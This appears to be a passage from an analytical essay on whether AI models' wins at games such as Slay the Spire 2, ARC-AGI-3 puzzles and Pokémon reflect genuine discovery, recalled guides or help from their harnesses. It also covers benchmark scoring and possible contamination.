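The developer started with the Necrobinder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Claude Opus 4.6 played four games between them and never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion called Osty, who takes damage in the player's place. Some cards increase Osty's health, and one of the starting cards deals extra damage equal to that health, so building up Osty improves both defence and attack. Claude received text explaining this every turn, but it never based its play on it or wrote in its notes that it was confused.

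Opus then played the Ironclad and did better, getting through the first act and far into the second. There it met a boss that wasn't in the first game, a giant sandworm with a timer that counts down from 4. The player can delay the countdown by playing a card called Frantic Escape. The game only hints at what happens when the timer reaches zero. Opus chose not to play the card so it could see what would happen, and died four turns later.

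This is in some ways a better comparison than the one between FireRed and the hack, because the model, the harness and most of the game stayed the same while the character changed. But other factors could also explain the difference. The developer considers the Ironclad a simpler character, the weaker Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder games, and Opus played the Ironclad last, when it could consult notes from earlier games. The developer also didn't test any human beginners. People struggle with the game too, winning only 16% of games at the easiest setting, according to Mega Crit's figures for 240 million games.

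What Claude had read also made it play worse. It kept refusing new cards to keep its deck small, which is sensible advice for later in the game but disastrous at the start, when the deck is weak. It seems to have remembered the advice but not when it applies.

### Winning with rules and advice in the prompt

Other researchers soon had better results at the sequel's easiest setting. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play as the Silent. Before each decision, their harness sent the model a new message that could include the relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and short strategy guides for the current type of situation.

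Gemini won 3 of 10 games in the most basic version, which filtered out hints and had no strategy guides or summaries. It won 4 of 10 with a fuller prompt, and 6 of 10 in each of three versions with strategy guides. The model came out before the sequel, so it can't have won by remembering guides to that game, although it had presumably read about the Silent from the first game.

These figures don't show that the strategy guides helped. If the guides made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 wins out of 10 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference even when all the games were pooled (18 wins out of 30 with guides, 7 out of 20 without).

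Two other models, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost all five of their games with the guides and all five without them. The guides helped Qwen get further but seemed to hold DeepSeek back. Cheng and colleagues had developed the guides from Gemini's games, so the advice may not have suited the other models.

Gemini itself lost all ten games it played in two other developers' harnesses, which sent the growing history of the game again at every decision. Those harnesses also differed in other ways, and one often produced invalid moves. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a loss at a new game as proof that the model depends on old guides.

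Information from experienced players can help in other forms too. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports in its survey of Slay the Spire programs that a project called DemoEvolve used recordings of people playing the sequel to improve a model's harness. The model's average floor reached as the Ironclad rose from 18.17 to 28.83 in versions of the tower that hadn't been used to develop the harness. The model could apply what those players knew to new layouts, much as a reader of a good strategy guide can.

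### SpireClimb

The win rates that Chen reported for the original game come from SpireClimb, an Epoch AI test that also covers the sequel. Models must play by clicking on the screen, for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the original's easiest setting. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

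The original game is nearly a decade old and the models know a lot about it, so Epoch AI also had them play the sequel. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, about twice its rate in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Astra plays better without guides. Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win about 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and 95% at the sequel's.

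Human win rates can be used to adjust roughly for the difference in difficulty. Top players win 85% of games in the original, or about 5.7 wins per loss, and 95% in the sequel, or 19 wins per loss, so their odds are about 3.4 times better in the sequel. Astra's odds rise from about 0.20 to 0.54, or 2.6 times. Astra therefore gained slightly less from the easier setting than people did, which is what we would expect if it had lost some useful knowledge. But the difference is small, the human rates are estimates, and people have also had less time to practise the sequel.

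A model that won the original mainly by remembering which cards and choices were best should have done much worse in the sequel, but Astra didn't. Mantell and Stewart reasonably conclude that the top models' scores on the original "didn't come solely from prior knowledge". The result doesn't show how much Astra relied on general strategy from the first game, or on anything it may have read about the second.

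With enough practice, the original game's hardest setting can be beaten without any reading. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that isn't a language model and started with almost no knowledge of how the game works. It learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 3,800 years. It then won 90 out of 100 games as the Ironclad.

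## Can models solve games that nobody has written about?

*Slay the Spire 2* is new, but it shares three characters and much of its basic strategy with a game described in models' training data. A stricter test of unaided discovery needs a game that had no guide and no close relative when the developer trained the model. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a studio to make such games, and in March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a test with 135 of them. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, explains why in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*: "It's easy to solve a puzzle if you've seen it before".

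### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses a key, clicks a square or undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to send its move, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In an invented example, one key turns a bar, another makes it longer, and the level ends when the bar touches a square of its own colour. The model would have to notice both effects, guess that touching the square might matter, and plan the moves.

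The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know from reading or culture. The games contain no words, letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as flowers, and green doesn't mean "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, the idea that objects persist and can collide, and a sense that some objects pursue goals. The games' public names are codes like ls20, because a descriptive name could give away what to do.

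Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers compared their own games in pairs and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Nobody can run this check against every published game, so the claim that the games resemble nothing else depends on the designers' judgement.

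The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models over the internet and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each game, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The games are short, with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

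### How the score works

A player can sometimes finish a level by trying everything, so the Foundation scores models on how few actions they need. The score for a completed level, subject to a cap, is

(human actions ÷ model actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. If it needs 20, it scores 25%. The cap prevents one unusually quick level from making up for failures elsewhere. In official tests, the Foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4% and an uncompleted one scores nothing.

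Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that took as many actions as people did on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40% for that game. If it took twice as many, it would score 10%.

### Why the first models failed

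At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of any leading model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so all four must have left most of the levels unfinished.

The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't turn this into a rule they could use. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy a target pattern.

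The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted actions on that theory. Knowledge of another game made the model play worse, as it did when Gemini searched for the Tea in Pokémon Blue.

Opus 4.7 misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character in a game called ka59, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still finished it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and it kept clicking on the targets instead.

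Opus 4.7 also finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the harnesses were different and ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves while Pokémon Red doesn't. Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 result shows that Opus 4.7 was very poor at quickly working out unfamiliar games, despite finishing Pokémon Red.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

Scores rose very quickly from July. These are some of the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*, with the best launch score added for comparison:

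| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

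GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what the model could remember between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes and loses any reasoning they leave out. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses it when it gets too long. Neither harness contains hints about the games, so outside knowledge of the solutions does not explain the gap between the two scores.

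OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%. According to a disclaimer there, scores are the best at any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that rerunning tests under different conditions in this way is "better for their marketing". The setting made little difference when the harness preserved Astra's reasoning, with scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

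Many smaller or cheaper models still can't play these games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 2.55% in November, although it got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's earlier test. In that test, the solver works out a rule from a few examples on a page. Working out a rule from given examples is evidently much easier for these models than deciding what to try in order to discover one.

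### How Astra worked out the rules

Recordings of Astra's play show that, unlike the models of the spring, it wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it made up during the game. In a game called s5i5, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan for changing two mechanisms, which the model identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded where to click for each operation. In another game, the model kept track of the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

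Astra also played in a different harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. The people who tested the games had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint work of the model and the software.

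These notes and programs are better evidence of discovery than a model's statement that it is working something out. If Astra had misunderstood what a control did, its plan would have failed, and it would have had to revise the rule or lose actions. Opus 4.7 completed one level of ka59 with a false theory, but completing almost every level of 55 games that way would be very hard.

When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The Foundation had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

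The comparison somewhat favors the model. The Foundation paid people a bonus for each game they solved, so they had little reason to save actions, while Astra could reason at length before every move without lowering its score. Astra's run at high effort cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A low action count could also be a sign that Astra had seen the games before, because a player who already knows the rules doesn't need to explore. The Foundation estimates the fewest actions a fully informed player needs for each game. If Astra had come close to that number from the first level onwards, recall would be a serious possibility. The published comparison is with the human median, which is less useful for detecting recall.

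### Had the models practised on similar games?

The strongest reason for doubt is that developers may have trained their models on games like these, which would be a kind of soft contamination. A developer could have a model invent thousands of small grid games and attempt them, then train it on the successful attempts.

The Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. In one run, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the code numbers those tests use, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the code. The Foundation tries to exclude specially prepared models from its official results for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect what the companies train on.

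Practice on similar games would have taught a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves, but it wouldn't have supplied the solutions. The model would still have had to find out what the keys did in each private game, much as a person who plays a lot of puzzle games still has to solve the next one. In the terms used earlier, the practice would have given the model know-how rather than facts to recall.

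Practice games would weaken a different claim, that the model is intelligent. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts practice as experience, so a model that needed a million practice games would get much less credit for its score. Its skill might also be limited to small grid puzzles. To find out, we need to look at how models do in unfamiliar games of other kinds.

The private games could also have leaked. The Foundation tests models through the companies' services, so a company could in principle keep records of the games and train on them. The Foundation acknowledges a small risk of this. Leakage is an unlikely explanation for Astra's result, because OpenAI's previous model had scored less than 8% and records of its play would have contained few solutions. It is slightly more plausible for the scores in November, because by then stronger models had solved most of the games.

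The Foundation also doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. Every game in the test has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A person can usually finish one in minutes. Success in these games is therefore strong evidence that a model can discover rules in a small, closed world, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a game that takes days and has many goals at once.

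### A ten-room dungeon

A much smaller test used a short text adventure instead of coloured grids. Its author wrote the game from scratch in April 2026 so that no model could have read a solution. The player explores ten rooms and needs three keys to open the last door. One key is in a container visible only by the light of glowing moss, so the player has to put out the torch to find it. The player gets another by focusing light on a panel with a magnifying glass, and the third by ringing a bell near a secret compartment.

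To reach the keys, the player must also rotate a room. The player finds a handle, fits it to a crank and turns the crank, but the room that moves is two rooms away. A diagram beside the crank changes with each turn, and earlier models tended to conclude that the crank only changed the diagram. They also had trouble inferring that a gap in the south side of one room has to line up with a gap in the north side of the next.

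In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the dungeon. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but when it went to look, nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere. On the way to check, it made a note to look again at the hall's north arch. The lock hadn't changed, but the arch was now open, and the model corrected its explanation of what the crank did.

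The model had even more trouble with the magnifying glass. It formed three wrong theories, wasted seven turns, and almost left behind the lantern it needed for light. It finished in 76 turns, while a perfect game takes 48. A model that remembered the solution would probably not have made these mistakes, and the author also checked that no hints had leaked into the run.

The harness helped the model considerably with method. It provided a map and made the model state theories and choose actions that would test them. The author had improved it over four months while watching models fail in this dungeon, and made the last changes the night before the win. Opus 5 may not have succeeded without the harness, and this was only one run. But the harness didn't contain the answers, so the model still had to discover what the crank moved. The author has since published an account with the solutions,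 so later models may well have read about the dungeon.

### Learning a board game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 and the dungeon both test whether a model can work out a game on the first attempt. People also get better at a game by playing it repeatedly, and until recently models were very bad at this. When Epoch AI launched its test based on *Earthborne Rangers* in July 2026, the models' scores hardly changed from one playthrough to the next.

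Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's best score in the usual run of ten playthroughs with its best score in a run of only the two playthroughs that count. The difference is the model's learning score. This is a good way to separate practice from prior knowledge, because the model starts each run with the same memory of anything it has read.

At the time of the July audit, learning scores were about zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI had found that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives after practice in one version of the test, and that other leading models gained two to three. Ou's later update, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

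The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI recruited 15 players, and 13 completed the experiment. It compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. Unlike the models in the shorter runs, the players knew that their first games wouldn't count. They may have tried less hard at the start, which would exaggerate how much they learned, although Epoch AI saw no sign of this in its records.

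The models can retain lessons only through their notes and summaries of earlier play. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI in July, criticised this arrangement for making models look worse at learning than they might be. Epoch AI kept most of it because it wants to measure whether models can organise their own notes. Better note-taking seems to account for much of the recent progress.

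Epoch AI found little useful advice online about playing its version of *Earthborne Rangers* well, so models have to work out good strategy mostly by playing. The game isn't strictly novel, since people can buy it and write about it. The models also receive the rulebook, so they don't have to discover the rules.

Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts before Epoch AI banned the card that the model exploited, according to Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player in the experiment used the same card. Discovering what the card could do was impressive, since earlier models had missed it.

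### Togelius's view that models fail at new games

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who studies AI and games, has argued that models are poor at video games they haven't seen before. He adapted an older set of game tests for language models, and NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on the results: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." The interview dates from 30 March 2026 or earlier, as AInauten News summarised it that day under the same title.

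NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* sets out the fuller argument from a paper by Togelius and colleagues. Programs that learn by trial and error may need to play millions of games, and may still fail if the colours on the screen change. Programs that plan ahead need a fast simulation of the game, which is rarely available. Language models learn mostly from text rather than from sequences of situations and actions, and their well-known wins often depend on software written for a particular game. They also have no good way to build up knowledge over long periods of play.

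It was fair to say that models failed at new games in March 2026, when none of the leading ones scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but this is no longer true of all of them. Astra scored 62.7% on the private games even with a harness that gave it no special help, and later models did about as well as Astra did when its reasoning was preserved.

Togelius was nevertheless right that building up knowledge matters. Astra's score rose by 37 points when the harness preserved its reasoning, and the recent gains at *Earthborne Rangers* came as models learned to keep better notes. For these games, at least, better models with better ways of keeping their reasoning were enough to make progress, although Togelius and colleagues had thought it would probably require entirely new kinds of AI system.

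The paper also proposes a harder standard: an AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure or huge numbers of simulated games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of a game picked at random from a shop. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this standard because its games are so short. *Earthborne Rangers* comes closer. Ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours, and the best models now improve almost as much as people over that amount of play. But they play it as text, with the rulebook available. In a new commercial video game, they would also have to understand detailed moving images, find their way around and often react in time.

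### What this means for a Pokémon run

Claude Fable 5, the model that finished FireRed in June 2026, has no ARC-AGI-3 score. Scores from other months are a poor guide to how it would have done, because models improved so quickly that summer. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November. Fable 5 may have been able to work out unfamiliar games, or it may have performed much more like Opus 4.7.

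Even a high score wouldn't show how a model had played a documented game. Fable 5 knew about the parcel errand in advance, and even if it had been better at discovering such things, it would have had no reason to ignore what it knew.

For Astra and the strongest models since, the private games are far better evidence than any win at Pokémon or NetHack of whether a model would do well at a game it had never read about. That evidence is strongest for games that resemble the private ones. An unfamiliar role-playing game as long as FireRed would also test whether a model can keep what it discovers organised over tens of thousands of turns.

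## How much of the result comes from the software and people around the model?

The ARC Prize Foundation has published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the program only replays moves that people made earlier. The program is a walkthrough stored in a harness instead of in a model's weights, and nobody would credit a language model connected to it with beating the games.

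Most harnesses give far less help than this, but their help is still more directly relevant to whether a model's play was "autonomous" than anything the model has read, because someone chose to give it to the model during play, often with that game in mind.

Suppose a developer writes "go to Viridian City" before the game starts, and the harness shows the model that line when it is time to leave home. The run is still autonomous, because nobody intervened during play, but the model received advice that a person had written in advance. The model and the harness together needed no help, which is a weaker claim than that the model alone needed none.

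### What Gemini received in Pokémon Blue

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a good deal of help from Joel Zhang's harness. According to Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the harness drew a grid over a screenshot at each step and added facts from the game's memory, such as the character's position and the state of the team. The model needed these facts because it could hardly read the screen. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google admitting that Gemini struggled with the Game Boy's raw pixels, though it did very well on tests with real-world images.

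The harness also kept a map and sent it to the model as text. The map started blank and filled in as the character explored. It replaced the model's memory of where the character had been, whereas a published map of Kanto would also have shown places the character hadn't visited yet.

The helpers that handled difficult routes and boulder puzzles were other copies of Gemini with their own instructions. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of them. The pathfinder had to simulate a route-finding algorithm by reasoning alone and check the result against the map. The boulder helper's prompt explained how boulders move and what form a solution should take. Gemini did the reasoning in both cases, but a person had worked out what kind of reasoning each problem needed.

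A third copy, Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and pointed out mistakes. Its reviews included a "Walkthrough" that suggested what to do next. Zhang had considered supplying a real walkthrough but rejected the idea as unfair, so this one relied on Gemini's own knowledge of the game and was often wrong or incomplete.

This "Walkthrough" shows that help from memory and help from the harness can be hard to separate. The facts came from the model's weights, but the harness made the model recall them on a schedule and gave them to the copy that was playing. Regular reminders to recall the next step could help a lot if a model often fails to act on what it knows, even though the reminders contain no facts about the game.

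By mid-April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude, in about 68,000 actions against Claude's 215,000, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that Gemini's harness also gave it more detailed labels and the text map. Claude's harness had a tool that walked the character to any reachable square on the screen, but a commenter on the article points out that Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map the character had already explored. Zhang told viewers not to treat the two runs as a benchmark.

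The result also depends on the model. *Gemini 2.5* reports that putting a different Gemini model in the same harness strongly affected progress.

### Changes made while the game was running

Zhang was still developing the harness during the first run. For example, Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini used it to get through a maze in Team Rocket's hideout that it had previously failed to solve. Zhang also edited the prompt to discourage planning routes between floors, after noticing that the model made things up when it tried. The Decoder adds that Zhang limited the use of items for escaping caves and fixed glitches.

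Zhang denies that this was cheating, arguing that the changes improved the model's general reasoning and that Claude's developer had made similar refinements before going public. Zhang admits to one specific hint, that the model had to talk to a member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key, which the hideout's lift requires. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes another, a direct instruction to stay on the maze's floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

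Each general improvement may be fair on its own, but an operator who makes them during a run times them by watching where the model gets stuck. Suppose a hypothetical game has 40 obstacles and a model can pass 36 of them without any changes. The model never finishes on its own, but it does if the operator adds a new tool at each of the other four, even if none of the tools is specific to the obstacle that prompted it. Finishing then depends on the operator's willingness to keep adding tools as well as on the model.

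For the second run, Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and in that case to fix the problem and start again from the beginning. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini took about 406 hours to complete Pokémon Blue. The first run had already passed 406 hours in April, so the figure must come from a later run. A run under the second set of rules has a much better claim to be autonomous, though its harness still contained the tools Zhang had built in response to earlier failures.

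Claude's harness later gave it less help. According to a comment on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, recent versions no longer had the critic that tried to keep Claude from getting stuck, the hints about what was on the screen, or some of the general advice in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red without them. This makes it harder to credit the harness for the improvement, but there were other changes too, and nobody knows how the older models would have done on the new version.

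### Stopping the clock in Portal

The software around GPT-6 Astra helped it in *Portal* mainly by giving it time to choose its inputs. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the game through a modified tool, which kept the game paused until Astra sent a sequence of inputs, then ran them and paused the game again. During each pause, Astra received screenshots and data about its character's position.

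According to Tom's Hardware, Astra made 3,336 tool calls, which are requests from the model to the software around it. At OpenAI's usual prices they would have cost $571.18, though CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered them. The recordings last about 24 hours, and the game was paused for roughly 22 of them.

In *Portal*, the player opens two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings and passes from one to the other. Some chambers require quick, accurate shots or good timing, which are much easier for a player who can stop the game in mid-air and plan the next input. But neither a pause nor the character's position contains information about where the holes should go. The run is therefore poor evidence that Astra could play *Portal* at normal speed. The pauses do little to weaken the claim that it solved the puzzles, and a remembered walkthrough would weaken that claim more.

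Karten and colleagues note that the well-known Pokémon projects all freeze the game between actions. This let runs last hundreds of hours without penalizing the model for thinking slowly. Pausing matters less in Pokémon, because the game mostly waits for the player anyway.

### Jev and its list of choices

In September 2026, a program called Jev finished Pokémon Red. Jev is a decision model rather than a language model, so it receives a list of options and estimates which is best. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that the run took less than a week and that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through dead ends. The harness also contained objectives prepared before the run. When Jev had to choose the buttons itself, it couldn't leave the first town.

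The list of options removes much of the game's difficulty. A player picking at random from four sensible choices will be right about a quarter of the time, while one pressing buttons at random may need a very long time just to cross a room. The objectives remove more of the difficulty, since a player who always knows where to go next doesn't need to work out the story.

In *Jev plays Pokémon Red, live*, Christian Mathiesen, who made the project, has Professor Oak explain that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which sells software that guides people through other products, so Mathiesen had a reason to emphasise the guide. But Jev's failure to leave the first town supports the claim.

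Downing's headline contrasts Jev with chatbots that "stalled for months" in the same game. The comparison is weak evidence of which plays better, because Claude had to find its own way through Pokémon Red on its public stream. Jev's run might still count as autonomous because its coach was another model and not a person, but it would be wrong to say that Jev beat the game by itself.

### Two measurements of what a harness adds

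Most of these runs changed the model, the game and the harness all at once. Two projects come closer to isolating the harness.

The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% both with and without the Duke harness.

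The result for TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could see the grid well enough and send its moves correctly, since neither of those had changed. It had lacked a suitable strategy, and people supplied one. The Foundation concludes that success with a hand-built harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its own example is more mixed, because the harness worked in TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had started from, but was useless in another game they hadn't seen.

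The 97.1 points in TR87 can't be credited to the harness alone, because a harness with no model, or with a much weaker one, would presumably have scored close to zero too. When a result needs both, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. We can only measure how much the score changes when one of them changes, and that measurement applies only to that combination of model and game. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is smaller, and it came from a harness that only preserved the model's reasoning.

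The second measurement comes from the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that Karten and colleagues ran in 2025. In its speedrunning track, programs played *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader as fast as possible. The game kept running while they computed their next action. The competition measured progress by 15 milestones. An average human player needed 1 hour and 22 minutes.

Leading models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops. The organisers' harness, which provided route-finding, memory and specialised helpers, allowed a comparison of five leading models on equal terms. The fastest, Gemini 3 Flash, reached every milestone in about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached them all, but took about 6 to 21 hours per run.

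The type of harness also mattered. The organisers gave game-playing tools to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general-purpose programs that let models work on code. The same models that did well in the organisers' harness kept losing track of their progress in these programs.

Karten and colleagues call a harness a prerequisite for any progress in this game. That was fair for the models they tested, but newer models need a much less extensive harness. Fable 5 won its first badge in FireRed in July 2026 using only screenshots and its own notes, although the game waited for its input and it still depended on the harness to store those notes.

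Twenty-two teams entered the speedrunning track and six finished. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 13 seconds, using a small neural network rather than a large language model to choose the moves. A language model had divided the task into smaller goals and written programs to achieve them. The team then used those programs to train the network.

Another team, Deepest, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a "Guidebook". It contained instructions to meet the rival on Route 103 and to choose Mudkip, which has an advantage over the first gym leader, along with pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Deepest finished fifth on time but used the fewest steps, 649 compared with Heatz's 1,608. The low step count is consistent with the guide reducing the need to explore, though the team's other tools may account for some of it.

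### The same hint in the harness and in the weights

A model could also have learned the fact in Zhang's hint about the Lift Key from its training, since any complete walkthrough of the original games has to explain how to get the key.

| | Hint in the harness | Hint in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who put it there? | Zhang | A player who wrote a guide, then a company that collected the page along with countless others |
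| Was it meant for this run? | Yes, for this model at this obstacle | No, the writer had human players in mind |
| Can other people inspect it? | Yes, if the developer publishes the harness and its prompts | Only indirectly, by questioning the model or reading its logs |
| Can somebody remove it? | Yes, by deleting a line | Not cleanly |

Zhang's hint and a hint in the model's weights both rule out unaided discovery. Only Zhang's also weakens the claim that nobody helped during the run, because a person noticed the problem and supplied the answer. A hint in the weights could be just as useful to the model, but nobody supplied it in response to that problem.

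Help from the harness is easier to isolate than knowledge in the weights, because a developer can remove it and run the game again, as the Foundation did with the Duke harness. But this is rarely practical in long games. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs per model and perhaps a year, by which time newer models would be out. Many developers also keep their harnesses private, so outsiders can't check them for hints any more easily than they can check the weights.

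A guide in the harness can also mislead a model. When the PokéAgent organisers gave their system access to a wiki, it sometimes played worse because it found contradictory information or applied advice meant for another version of the game. They turned the feature off. Gemini made the same kind of mistake when it searched for the Tea, but it was relying on what it had read in training, which its developers couldn't turn off.

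### People use tools too

One could reply that people also draw maps, keep notes and pause the game to think. Zhang defends the map in Gemini's harness on these grounds, arguing that people build up a map in their heads as they play and that the harness made up for current models' inability to do so.

The anonymous *Research Notes* tries to turn this idea into a rule. Help is fair if it works around something models aren't built for, such as long-term memory or good vision, and still leaves the model to reason and make most of the decisions. The rule was hard to apply. For example, the harness had to tell the models which town they were in, or they would invent a location and act on it. Even then, they sometimes argued that the label was wrong, until the prompt included a stern instruction to trust it. A person gets the same information by glancing at the screen, so the label seems fair.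 The author was less sure about instructing a model to label each door after walking through it, since deciding what to write down is part of playing well.

A tool's contribution depends partly on what information it uses. Two PokéAgent teams, Deepest and Anthonys, used A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. Deepest's version planned only over squares the model had already seen, as a person with a pencil and paper could. Anthonys' version read the game's memory to find out which squares a character can walk on, information a player normally has to get by looking.

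It also matters who made the tool. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness for NetHack, so it deserves credit for that code in a way that Gemini doesn't for Zhang's pathfinder. People don't always use tools, though, and the Foundation's human testers solved the ARC-AGI-3 games without any. For that reason, the Foundation keeps specially built harnesses off the official leaderboard. It lists their scores on a separate leaderboard and warns against reading them as progress towards general intelligence.

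The boundary between harness and model also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. People first applied this technique from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Once developers build a technique into the model, it no longer looks like outside help. Few people would object in this case, because writing out one's reasoning is useful in any game, whereas a note about the Lift Key is useful in only one building in Kanto.

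## How should game and reasoning benchmarks deal with published solutions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare models by score. If a model has read a walkthrough of FireRed, one result becomes harder to interpret, but benchmark solutions in the training data affect every score on that benchmark. They can also distort the ranking, because some models will have read or retained more of the solutions than others.

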